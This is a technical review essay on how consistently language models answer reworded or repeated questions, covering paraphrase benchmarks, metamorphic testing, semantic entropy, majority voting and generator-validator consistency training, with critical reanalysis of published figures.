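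They also report how often answers change. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the original answer's grade differs from the majority grade across the wordings. The conflict rate, 67% in the example, is the share of questions on which answers to the different wordings get at least two different grades. The factual benchmarks have three possible grades because a model can decline to answer.

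### Stable averages, unstable answers

The 13 models were four GPT models up to GPT-4.1, two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B and six sizes of Qwen3. The newest of them date from 2025. Average accuracy usually stayed within five points of original accuracy and never moved by more than 7.3. Yet up to 23% of questions changed their grade, and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting grades. Some examples:

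| Model and test | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Right every time | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 11.4% |
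| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 23.3% |

Averages hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 4.3% of the questions right in the original wording but not in most wordings, and another 4.4% right in most wordings but not in the original.

The 23% figure covers different kinds of changes. For Qwen3-0.6B on MATH-500, every change was between a right and a wrong answer. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, the published flip rates imply that about half of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, the same model had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but got only 1.1% of the questions right, so almost none of those changes involved a right answer.

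The headline conflict rate of 47% for Qwen3-0.6B, however, seems too low. The paper's main results list a rate of 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. But GPT-4.1 got 94% of those questions right in the original wording and only 70% right in every wording, so it must have answered at least 24% of them correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The paper's detailed results imply conflict rates of about 27% for GPT-4.1 and 65% for Qwen3-0.6B.

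Larger models were generally more consistent. Reasoning also helped, but not on every benchmark. With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B answered 70% of TruthfulQA questions correctly every time, up from 44% without it, although the two figures cover partly different questions. But on SimpleQA, its mismatch rate rose from 15% to 20.5%. A model can redo a calculation by reasoning, but it can't derive an obscure fact that it fails to recall.

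### How many rewordings changed the meaning

To test the filters, five people compared about 1,250 rewordings with their originals. They agreed with the automatic check in 98.0% of cases on TruthfulQA and 92.4% on GSM8K. Each GSM8K question had about eight rewordings, so with an error rate of 7.6%, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording if the errors were spread at random. Faulty rewordings could therefore in principle account for GPT-4.1's entire 24-point drop on this benchmark, although a changed meaning doesn't always change the answer.

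Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with only those rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at about 13% for Llama-3-8B. They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That seems right for the weaker models. But the stricter filter cut the strongest models' mismatch rates by a third to a half, so bad rewordings probably explain much of their apparent instability on this benchmark.

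The rewordings came from a shared pool, so they are less likely to explain the differences between models. Of the GSM8K questions each model answered correctly in the original wording, GPT-4.1 had conflicting grades on 26% and Qwen3-0.6B on 64%.

### Rewording multiple-choice exams

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran a much larger test on multiple-choice questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini reword each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks five times, without changing the answer options or their order, and gave the questions to 34 models. On average, the models' answers changed with the wording for 15 to 30% of the questions.

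Most models scored lower on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a broad exam, 28 models did worse, one did better, and the other five scored about the same. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. A benchmark with fixed wording can therefore show which of two models is better while overstating how well both would do with other wordings.

Consistency alone is not evidence of ability. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Several of the weakest models had nearly identical scores of 22 to 27%, the scores they would get by picking the same option every time.

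Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the wording of older benchmarks. Their evidence is weak, since the correlation between a benchmark's age and the number of models that did worse is based on only six benchmarks and isn't statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that models also get rewordings right after missing the original, which memorised wording can't explain. Still, average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 of their models when the questions were reworded, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Both memorisation and faulty rewordings could have contributed to such a uniform drop.

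Lunardi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence that their rewordings kept the meaning. Models averaged 54% on both the first and fifth rewordings, which suggests that the two were equally good but not that either was faithful to the original.

### Hallucination under paraphrase

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In hallucination under paraphrase, the model answers the original question correctly but hallucinates an answer when the question is reworded.

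A model that loses a correct answer when a question is reworded may decline to answer instead of giving a false answer. When GPT-4o had answered a SimpleQA question correctly, the majority grade across the wordings was something other than "correct" 32% of the time. Going by the majority grades, its share of unanswered questions rose from 56% to 66%, and its share of false answers fell from 24% to 18%. Rewording made GPT-4o less accurate but, overall, less likely to give a false answer. Llama-3-8B's share of false answers, by contrast, rose from 39% to 42%.

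Faghih and colleagues treat a right answer to any wording of a question as evidence of latent knowledge, and attribute wrong answers to other wordings to a failure to retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the question is open-ended, since a model guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from.

This argument is convincing for some questions but weak for those with only a few likely answers. For example, a model that doesn't know the language of a film can do fairly well by guessing English. Extra wordings also give a model more chances to guess right, a weakness that coverage shares. If a model has an independent 10% chance of guessing right under each of nine wordings, it will be right at least once 61% of the time.

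As in the trivia-grading tests, selecting questions that a model first answered correctly exaggerates the failures, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. The changes from wrong to right show how large this effect might be. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so the original wording had no special advantage.

Researchers could distinguish unstable recall from luck by sampling many answers to each wording. If a model gives the right answer in 95% of runs under one wording and 5% under another, the wording controls whether it recalls the fact. If it gives the right answer in about 15% of runs under both, it was mostly guessing. For results between these cases, "knows" is probably too blunt a word, and the rates are more informative. People would still have to check that the rewording didn't change the question's meaning.

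Faghih and colleagues also tried to use the supposed latent knowledge by having models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, some largely because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so the answers it gave became less reliable. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong answers, while GPT-4o got worse.

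### Training a model to find rewordings that fail

Ordinary rewordings might miss a model's worst failures. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, therefore trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to search for them. In the first stage, it learned to write varied rewordings that DeepSeek-V3 accepted as having the same meaning. In the second, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B tried to answer each rewording, using only questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The reward was

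*R* = 1 + *D* + *E* if the meaning is the same and the answer is not fully right, and 0 otherwise.

*D* is higher for rewordings that differ more from the others in their group. *E* is 1 if the answer is partly right (for example, too general) and 2 if it is wrong.

Yu and colleagues then tested other models on questions they had originally answered correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of questions the model got wrong after one rewording, and the second is the share it got wrong on at least one of five rewordings. Both figures count only rewordings that passed the meaning check.

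| Answering model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% / 87% | 38% / 82% | 48% / 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% / 50% | 50% / 65% | 42% / 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% / 26% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 15% |

GPT-5 was much more robust than the others. Some of its remaining errors may not be genuine, because rewarding rewordings that cause errors also favours ones that change the meaning but still pass the judge. On TruthfulQA, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.5% of the rewordings, while human annotators accepted 83% of a sample. If the sample is typical, about 4.5% of all rewordings passed the judge when people would have rejected them, which is not far below GPT-5's 6% error rate.

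The instructions also asked for "confusing stylistic patterns", such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so the results don't show how often everyday rewording causes errors. Some of the errors were failures to answer rather than invented answers. In one published example, the model answered "unknown" to the reworded question when the right answer was "spanish".

The training made the generator more effective, mainly by teaching it to preserve meaning. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the error rate after one rewording was 30% with the untrained generator and 46% with the trained one. The untrained generator kept the meaning only 65% of the time, compared with 87% after training. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives errors on about 47% of valid rewordings before training and 52% after. The figure is also 52% for rewordings by DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially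 trained for the task.

Yu and colleagues looked for what made some rewordings harmful, but neither length nor grammatical complexity clearly separated them from the harmless ones. They then compared how strongly each layer of Qwen2.5-3B favoured the first token of the right answer over that of the wrong one. In their examples, later layers increasingly favoured the right answer when the model was given the original question, but shifted towards the wrong one when it was given the rewording. The last layer had to show this difference because it determines the answer. The analysis suggests that the two wordings diverge in the later layers, but it doesn't explain why.

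The rewordings were also useful as training data. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reworded SimpleQuestions items paired with the right answers, then tested it on new questions:

| Test and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, average accuracy | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| SimpleQuestions, right every time | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| SimpleQuestions, right at least once | 38.3% | 35.4% |
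| PopQA, average accuracy | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| PopQA, right every time | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| PopQA, right at least once | 24.3% | 23.0% |

The model became more consistent without covering more questions, which fits the idea that training made it give more reliably the answers it could already sometimes give. The gains also appeared on rewordings written by other models. But the only published comparison is with the model before this training, so training on the original wordings alone might have produced some of the same improvement.

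### The same problem with other numbers

A stricter test of whether a model has a general method is to change details that the method should handle. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

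These variations all require the same reasoning, but they are not paraphrases, because changing *M* changes the answer. The researchers ran every version at least 30 times so they could separate the effect of the numbers from variation between runs. In 60 runs per version, GPT-4 was almost never right with one pair of numbers and almost always right with another. Changing the instructions, including asking the model to think carefully, did not remove the difference.

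Control problems about the same family ruled out some simple explanations. Models that failed on the original problem could say how many siblings Alice has and how many girls are in the family. The number of girls is *M* + 1, the same as the answer to the original problem. The models could therefore do the addition and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her as one of her brother's sisters.

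Reasoning models did better, but their accuracy still varied. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scores 97% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on that version also differed widely depending on the numbers used. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly.

Some models may do well because the problem was in their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, nearly always solved it but did badly on a similar, unpublished version that featured both Alice and Bob. The researchers reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that Claude was trained on it too. They also acknowledge that their variations lack diversity. With four to six sets of numbers per problem, the study can show that the numbers affect performance but not which property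 of the numbers is responsible.

### The same question on different days

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but the charity found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

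Full Fact's definition of consistency covers both answers given over time and answers to different wordings of a question. Asking an identical question every day measures only consistency over time. If an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the cause may be random sampling, a model update or new search results, none of which shows that the chatbot is sensitive to wording.

A consistent answer can also be wrong. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. A reliable chatbot has to change its answer if the rules change during the ten weeks.

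### Newer models

Tests of 2026 models suggest that plain rewording is now a smaller problem than logical restructuring. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and three older models on 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations. Every model answered both the original question and a simple rephrasing correctly at least 94% of the time.

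Negations caused more errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions. It did worst when a rule such as "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The two rules are equivalent, but the second takes an extra step to apply, so some of these errors reflect a harder problem as well as a different wording.

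More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score for all five versions to 85.4%. It left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%, because two large changes cancelled out. GPT-5.4's score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It began answering "Cannot be determined" to many of the "all" and "some" questions, and Gu and Chen counted every such answer as wrong. Whether some of these answers are wrong may depend on convention, since in modern logic "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that there is a white unicorn.

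*When Protection Overrides Consequences (2026)* reports no reliable average shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Individual answers can still change when the average stays steady, as the SimpleQA results show.

The broadest test of frontier models is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 easy questions about text and images, in families of four related prompts. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the prompts in a family differ in wording, objects or layout, so they are not pure paraphrases. The questions are harder for models than they look, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that had caused an error in at least one of five models.

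The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They were right at least once in every family of prompts, but on average they were right every time in only 85.8% of families. The highest share was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the models, 73% of errors involved visual perception.

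These figures are close to what independent errors would produce. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 92% chance of being right four times in a row, and one that is right 96% of the time has an 85% chance. The best models therefore seem to have few families that they always fail. The family score alone can't separate errors caused by the changes to the prompt from errors that would also have occurred if the model had answered the same prompt again.

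## Finding errors from disagreement when no oracle exists

The sum and the pencil question have the same answer, so if a model answers 127 to the first and 137 to the second, we know without an answer key that at least one answer is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong, but it lets us find errors on questions whose answers we don't know.

### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have used this logic since 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. It suits programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and checks whether the two outputs are related as the transformation implies. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. Since *x*² = (−*x*)², the program must return the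 same result for 3.7 and −3.7, and a tester can check this without knowing 3.7².

In general, a metamorphic relation for a program *f* has the form

*R*_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*_out(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

A test fails when the inputs satisfy *R*_in but the outputs don't satisfy *R*_out. Here are three relations for a language model:

| Relation | Source question | Follow-up question | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
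| Paraphrase | What is 4 × 28 + 15? | Ana has 15 pencils and buys four boxes of 28. How many does she have? | Same answer |
| Negation | True or false: 127 is a prime number. | True or false: 127 is not a prime number. | Opposite answers |
| Swapped order | Is the Nile longer than the Danube? | Is the Danube longer than the Nile? | Not "yes" to both |

Passing such a test does not show that a model's answers are correct. A model that answers "false" and then "true" to the questions about 127 satisfies the negation relation, but both answers are wrong because 127 is prime.

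Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations from 44 of them. They built a tool that applies 36 of the relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and the open model Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence followed from another, rated the sentiment of a text, or identified how two people or things were related.

On average, 18% of the tests failed, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%. The 80% rate came from swapping two names whose relationship has a direction, so that "parent", for example, should become "child".

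Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, a later paper about the tool, describe a failure by GPT-4o. The model read that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to say, using only that information, what features glaciers form. It answered "unknown". After the tool had added some extra spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". The first answer is right under the instructions, because the passage doesn't say that glaciers form cirques. (They do, so the second answer would have been right in a geography lesson.)

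### How many of the alarms were real

Cho and colleagues examined a sample of the failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Their 2025 paper gives the sample size as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results section. The second figure fits the design better, since they drew three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, for a maximum of 972.

That figure weights every combination equally, so it doesn't estimate the share of all failures that were real. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

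The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but in a question about the capital of Chile, it changed "capital" to "apitpul". The relation *x*² = (−*x*)² can't go wrong like this, because a program can negate a number exactly.

Comparing answers caused other false alarms. The tool computed a similarity score to decide whether two free-text answers meant the same thing, and it often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of declining to answer. These failures accounted for 31% of the false alarms in question answering. When a model had to name a relation, two different answers could both be right, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no such problems, because that task allows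 only three answers, which the tool could compare exactly.

A relation can also be valid for one kind of output and not another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, illustrates the method by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. But if the model gives a numerical score, as in Cho and colleagues' sentiment task, it could reasonably score the second sentence higher.

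The tests missed far more errors than they caught. Cho and colleagues used datasets with answer keys, so they could check how often the original answer was wrong. In the three-answer task, it was wrong in about 29% of the tests. Only 6% of all tests both had a wrong original answer and failed, so a single test missed about four fifths of the wrong answers, usually because the model made the same or a similar mistake on the follow-up. Applying many relations to each question would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

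Chance contributed to some of the conflicts. When Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, 28% failed every time and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They conclude that random variation isn't a major concern. That is reasonable if the aim is to find wrong answers, because two conflicting answers can't both be right, whatever caused the conflict. Random variation matters more if the aim is to show that the transformation confused the model.

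The survey by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also describes ways to create more varied tests. DrHall prompts a model with the same question in several languages or with different kinds of reasoning, and compares the answers. Drowzee uses rules of logic to derive new questions from known facts in a source such as Wikipedia. Because it compares the answers with known facts, it can catch a false answer that the model gives consistently, but it depends on an oracle for those facts.

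### Measuring the spread of repeated answers

A simpler test is to ask the model the same question several times with random sampling switched on. Most samples should agree if the model has learned the answer, but they may differ if it is making something up. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, checks for contradictions between samples.

Much of the later work builds on semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

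The method has three steps. The model first answers the question ten times. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. Finally, a program computes

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of the group *c* and the sum covers all groups. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group works about as well. With ten samples, this gives:

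| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The entropy in the second row is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30. This is higher than the entropy of the even split below it, although the second row's most common answer has more support. Semantic entropy measures how scattered the answers are, which is not quite the same as the chance that the most common one is wrong.

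Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, science questions and simple arithmetic problems, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every difference in wording as a different answer.

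The model's judgement of its own answer scored 0.70, even though the prompt included up to 20 marked examples and the model's other attempts. In these models, disagreement between samples was a better sign of error than the model's own verdict. This may not hold for newer models, since self-judgement seemed to improve with size.

Grouping by meaning can fail too. When some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

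Long answers need an extra stage because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a weakness in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. When one false claim directly followed another, the second had 28 to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first. This is probably because the model treats the first false claim as fact and continues from it with less uncertainty.

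Other work has reduced the amount of sampling required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which aim to provide a similar signal without repeated sampling.

### Errors that every sample repeats

A model that makes the same mistake every time passes all these tests, because its answers agree across paraphrases and its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors, which a model might learn from a common misconception in its training data.

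In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They counted an error as consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, but consistent errors were not. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. This drop follows almost automatically from the definition, since an error that never varies produces no spread to measure. The drops in other methods are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, self-judgement fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and a probe of the model's activations, trained on a different dataset, fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Adding a probe of a second model's activations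 as it read the same answer raised the score on consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83, so another model can help expose them.

How common such errors are depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations on one dataset were identical in all ten samples. It proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. This could make guesses easier to detect, but it wouldn't help with a falsehood the model has firmly learned.

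In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer each question 50 times on GPQA, a graduate science test with four options per question. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, but the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all questions, the majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, so strong agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

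Agreement was more useful when the model reasoned first. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 42% of the questions overall and on 28% of those with strong agreement. Ding didn't test GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, so GPT-4.1's poor result may be due as much to answering without reasoning as to the model itself.

The number of possible answers also affects how well agreement predicts correctness. Agreement was a better predictor on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and unrelated mistakes seldom coincide, than on GPQA, where there are only four options and they often do. Part of the agreement on GPQA also came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options. A metamorphic test that shuffles the options can reveal this preference, but repeating the same question can't.

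Rewording a question exposes some errors that repeating it does not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and varied the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. In 62% of cases, at least one variation produced the right answer. In 36%, every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt.

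Some of the 62% may be lucky guesses, since only 13 to 17% of the rewordings led to the right answer on a typical question of this kind. A majority vote over the rewordings would usually still have been wrong.

An error that survives every rewording can also vary from one answer to the next. A model that names a different wrong city each time is always wrong but never consistent. This may explain why seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about the same share of the persistent errors (34%) as of the recoverable ones (36%). (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that survive every rewording, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for arbitrary ones.)

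Telling the models they could say "I don't know" reduced persistent, confident errors from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the models expressed doubt instead. The detectors missed half of the confident errors that remained. The instruction is easy to add, but its value depends on how many correct answers the models would also withhold.

### When a majority vote helps

A majority vote among repeated samples from one model favors the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. If a model answers 127 in 85% of its runs, a vote among nine samples will produce 127 more than 99% of the time. But if on another question it gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer 55% of the time, a vote among nine samples lowers the chance of a right answer to 38%, and a vote among 101 lowers it to about 16%.

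Voting on verdicts works the same way. Mazdarani and Toxtli found that it helped one model locate errors after suitable training, when its remaining mistakes were mostly random. Without training, voting reduced GPT-OSS 20B's score on one verification measure from 76% to 32%. They attribute the drop to voting reinforcing a wrong rule, but that can't be the whole explanation if the measure counts correct yes-or-no verdicts. If single verdicts are right 76% of the time on average, the model must give the right verdict more often than not on at least 52% of the items. A large vote would get those items right, so it should score at least 52%, not 32%. Something else, such as the sampling settings, probably changed too.

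Using different voters helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of them will be wrong only 2% of the time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) adds the possibility of a shared failure to this calculation. If a shared failure occurs with probability *q*, then

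chance of a wrong majority = (1 − *q*) · *H*₉(*p*) + *q* · *H*₉(*r*),

where *p* is each voter's error rate on ordinary questions, *r* is its error rate during a shared failure, and *H*₉ is the chance that at least five of nine independent voters are wrong. Let one question in ten be misleading, with an error rate of 92% on those and 12% on the rest. Each model is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time. Adding more voters barely helps, because nearly all of the remaining errors are on the misleading questions.

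Real models do share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain some of the shortfall. The vote could still be a sensible choice without an answer key, because nobody would know which model was best.

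Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The legal figure of 87% doesn't contradict this, because it covers only models that had already missed the question. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen missed, including those Llama got right, and those questions didn't limit the model to a few options. A second model can therefore expose many errors even if the two tend to agree when both are wrong. This fits Liu's result that a panel of four model families chose better answers than repeated votes by one model.

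Voting cannot select an answer that no model gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models and found that all of them missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. Voting among them could therefore never score above 94.8%, unless some of the 17 reflect mistakes in the answer key. On GPQA, all the models missed the same 12.7% of questions when they had to write their own answers. Offering four options hides much of this problem because at least one of the 67 models is likely to guess correctly.

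Correlations between pairs of models, a common measure of how varied a group is, would have understated this risk. Chen used them to predict how often all 67 models would fail together on MATH-500 and got 2.3%, less than half the actual rate. Pairs of models can look fairly independent overall and still fail together on a few particular questions.

A group can use a voting threshold other than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models and used it to set the number of votes needed for acceptance. The best number depends on whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse, and on how often the voters fail together. Estimating that frequency requires questions with known answers, so anyone who relies on agreement still needs an oracle for a sample of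 the questions.

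## Training models to agree with their own judgements

Researchers have used models' contradictions to find errors, and have also trained models to contradict themselves less. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues use "validator" to mean a verifier, and call agreement between a model's answers and its judgements of them generator-validator consistency.

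### Keeping the pairs that agree

If we test consistency by asking a model for an answer and then asking whether that answer is correct, a model that always replies "correct" gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues fixed this in two ways. In three of their six tasks, they asked the generator for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a consistent verifier has to accept some and reject others. In the other three, the verifier chose between two options in random order, only one of which was the consistent choice. With these changes, a verifier that ignores what it reads scores about 50%.

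The tasks were:

- Arithmetic: add or subtract numbers of up to five digits.
- Planned arithmetic: change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that it comes to a different total.
- Trivia: answer general-knowledge questions.
- Style: rewrite a sentence to be more humorous, for example.
- Conflicting instructions: stay true to a persona whose beliefs clash with the task.
- Harmful questions: give a harmless reply.

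Excluding the harmful questions, to which both models always gave a stock reply, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time and GPT-4 75.8%. The open model Alpaca-30B was consistent 59.9% of the time across all six tasks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a later comparison of ten models, rescales such scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On that scale, GPT-4's 75.8% becomes 0.52 and Alpaca-30B's 59.9% becomes 0.20.

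To improve consistency, Li and colleagues had Alpaca-30B produce answers and verdicts, discarded the pairs that conflicted, and trained the model on the rest. The training maximises the average of

log *p*(answer | generator's prompt) + log *p*(verdict | verifier's prompt)

over the pairs that agree. The trained model then produces a new set of pairs for the next round. No oracle entered the training data. The last two rows below are averages of the published scores for the six tasks.

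| Alpaca-30B | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy at judging | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Score for generated answers | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |

The starting consistency is higher than 59.9% mainly because the model reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks here. Training on all the pairs, including the conflicting ones, left consistency at 63.4%, so filtering those out was essential.

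The filter works because an answer is more likely to be right if both roles support it, provided they don't make the same mistakes. On trivia, consistent answers matched the answer key about 10 percentage points more often than inconsistent ones.

In the third round, however, consistency rose slightly while the generated answers got worse. Most of the drop came from planned arithmetic, where the generator's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5% even though consistency was 97%. This is possibly because the verifier was prompted to check only whether the sum was correct, so an answer that changed two numbers instead of one could pass. The smaller Alpaca-7B showed a similar pattern on the style task, where its consistency rose from 61% to 82% but the score for its rewritten sentences fell from 61% to 60%.

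### Agreeing on the order of candidates

Li and colleagues' test covers only the generator's own answers, but people also use models to judge answers from elsewhere. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore compare how a model generates and judges answers across a set of candidates in *RankAlign*. They found, for example, that Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

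For each candidate, they compute two scores:

generator's score = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the answer's first token;

verifier's score = log [*p*(Yes) / *p*(No)].

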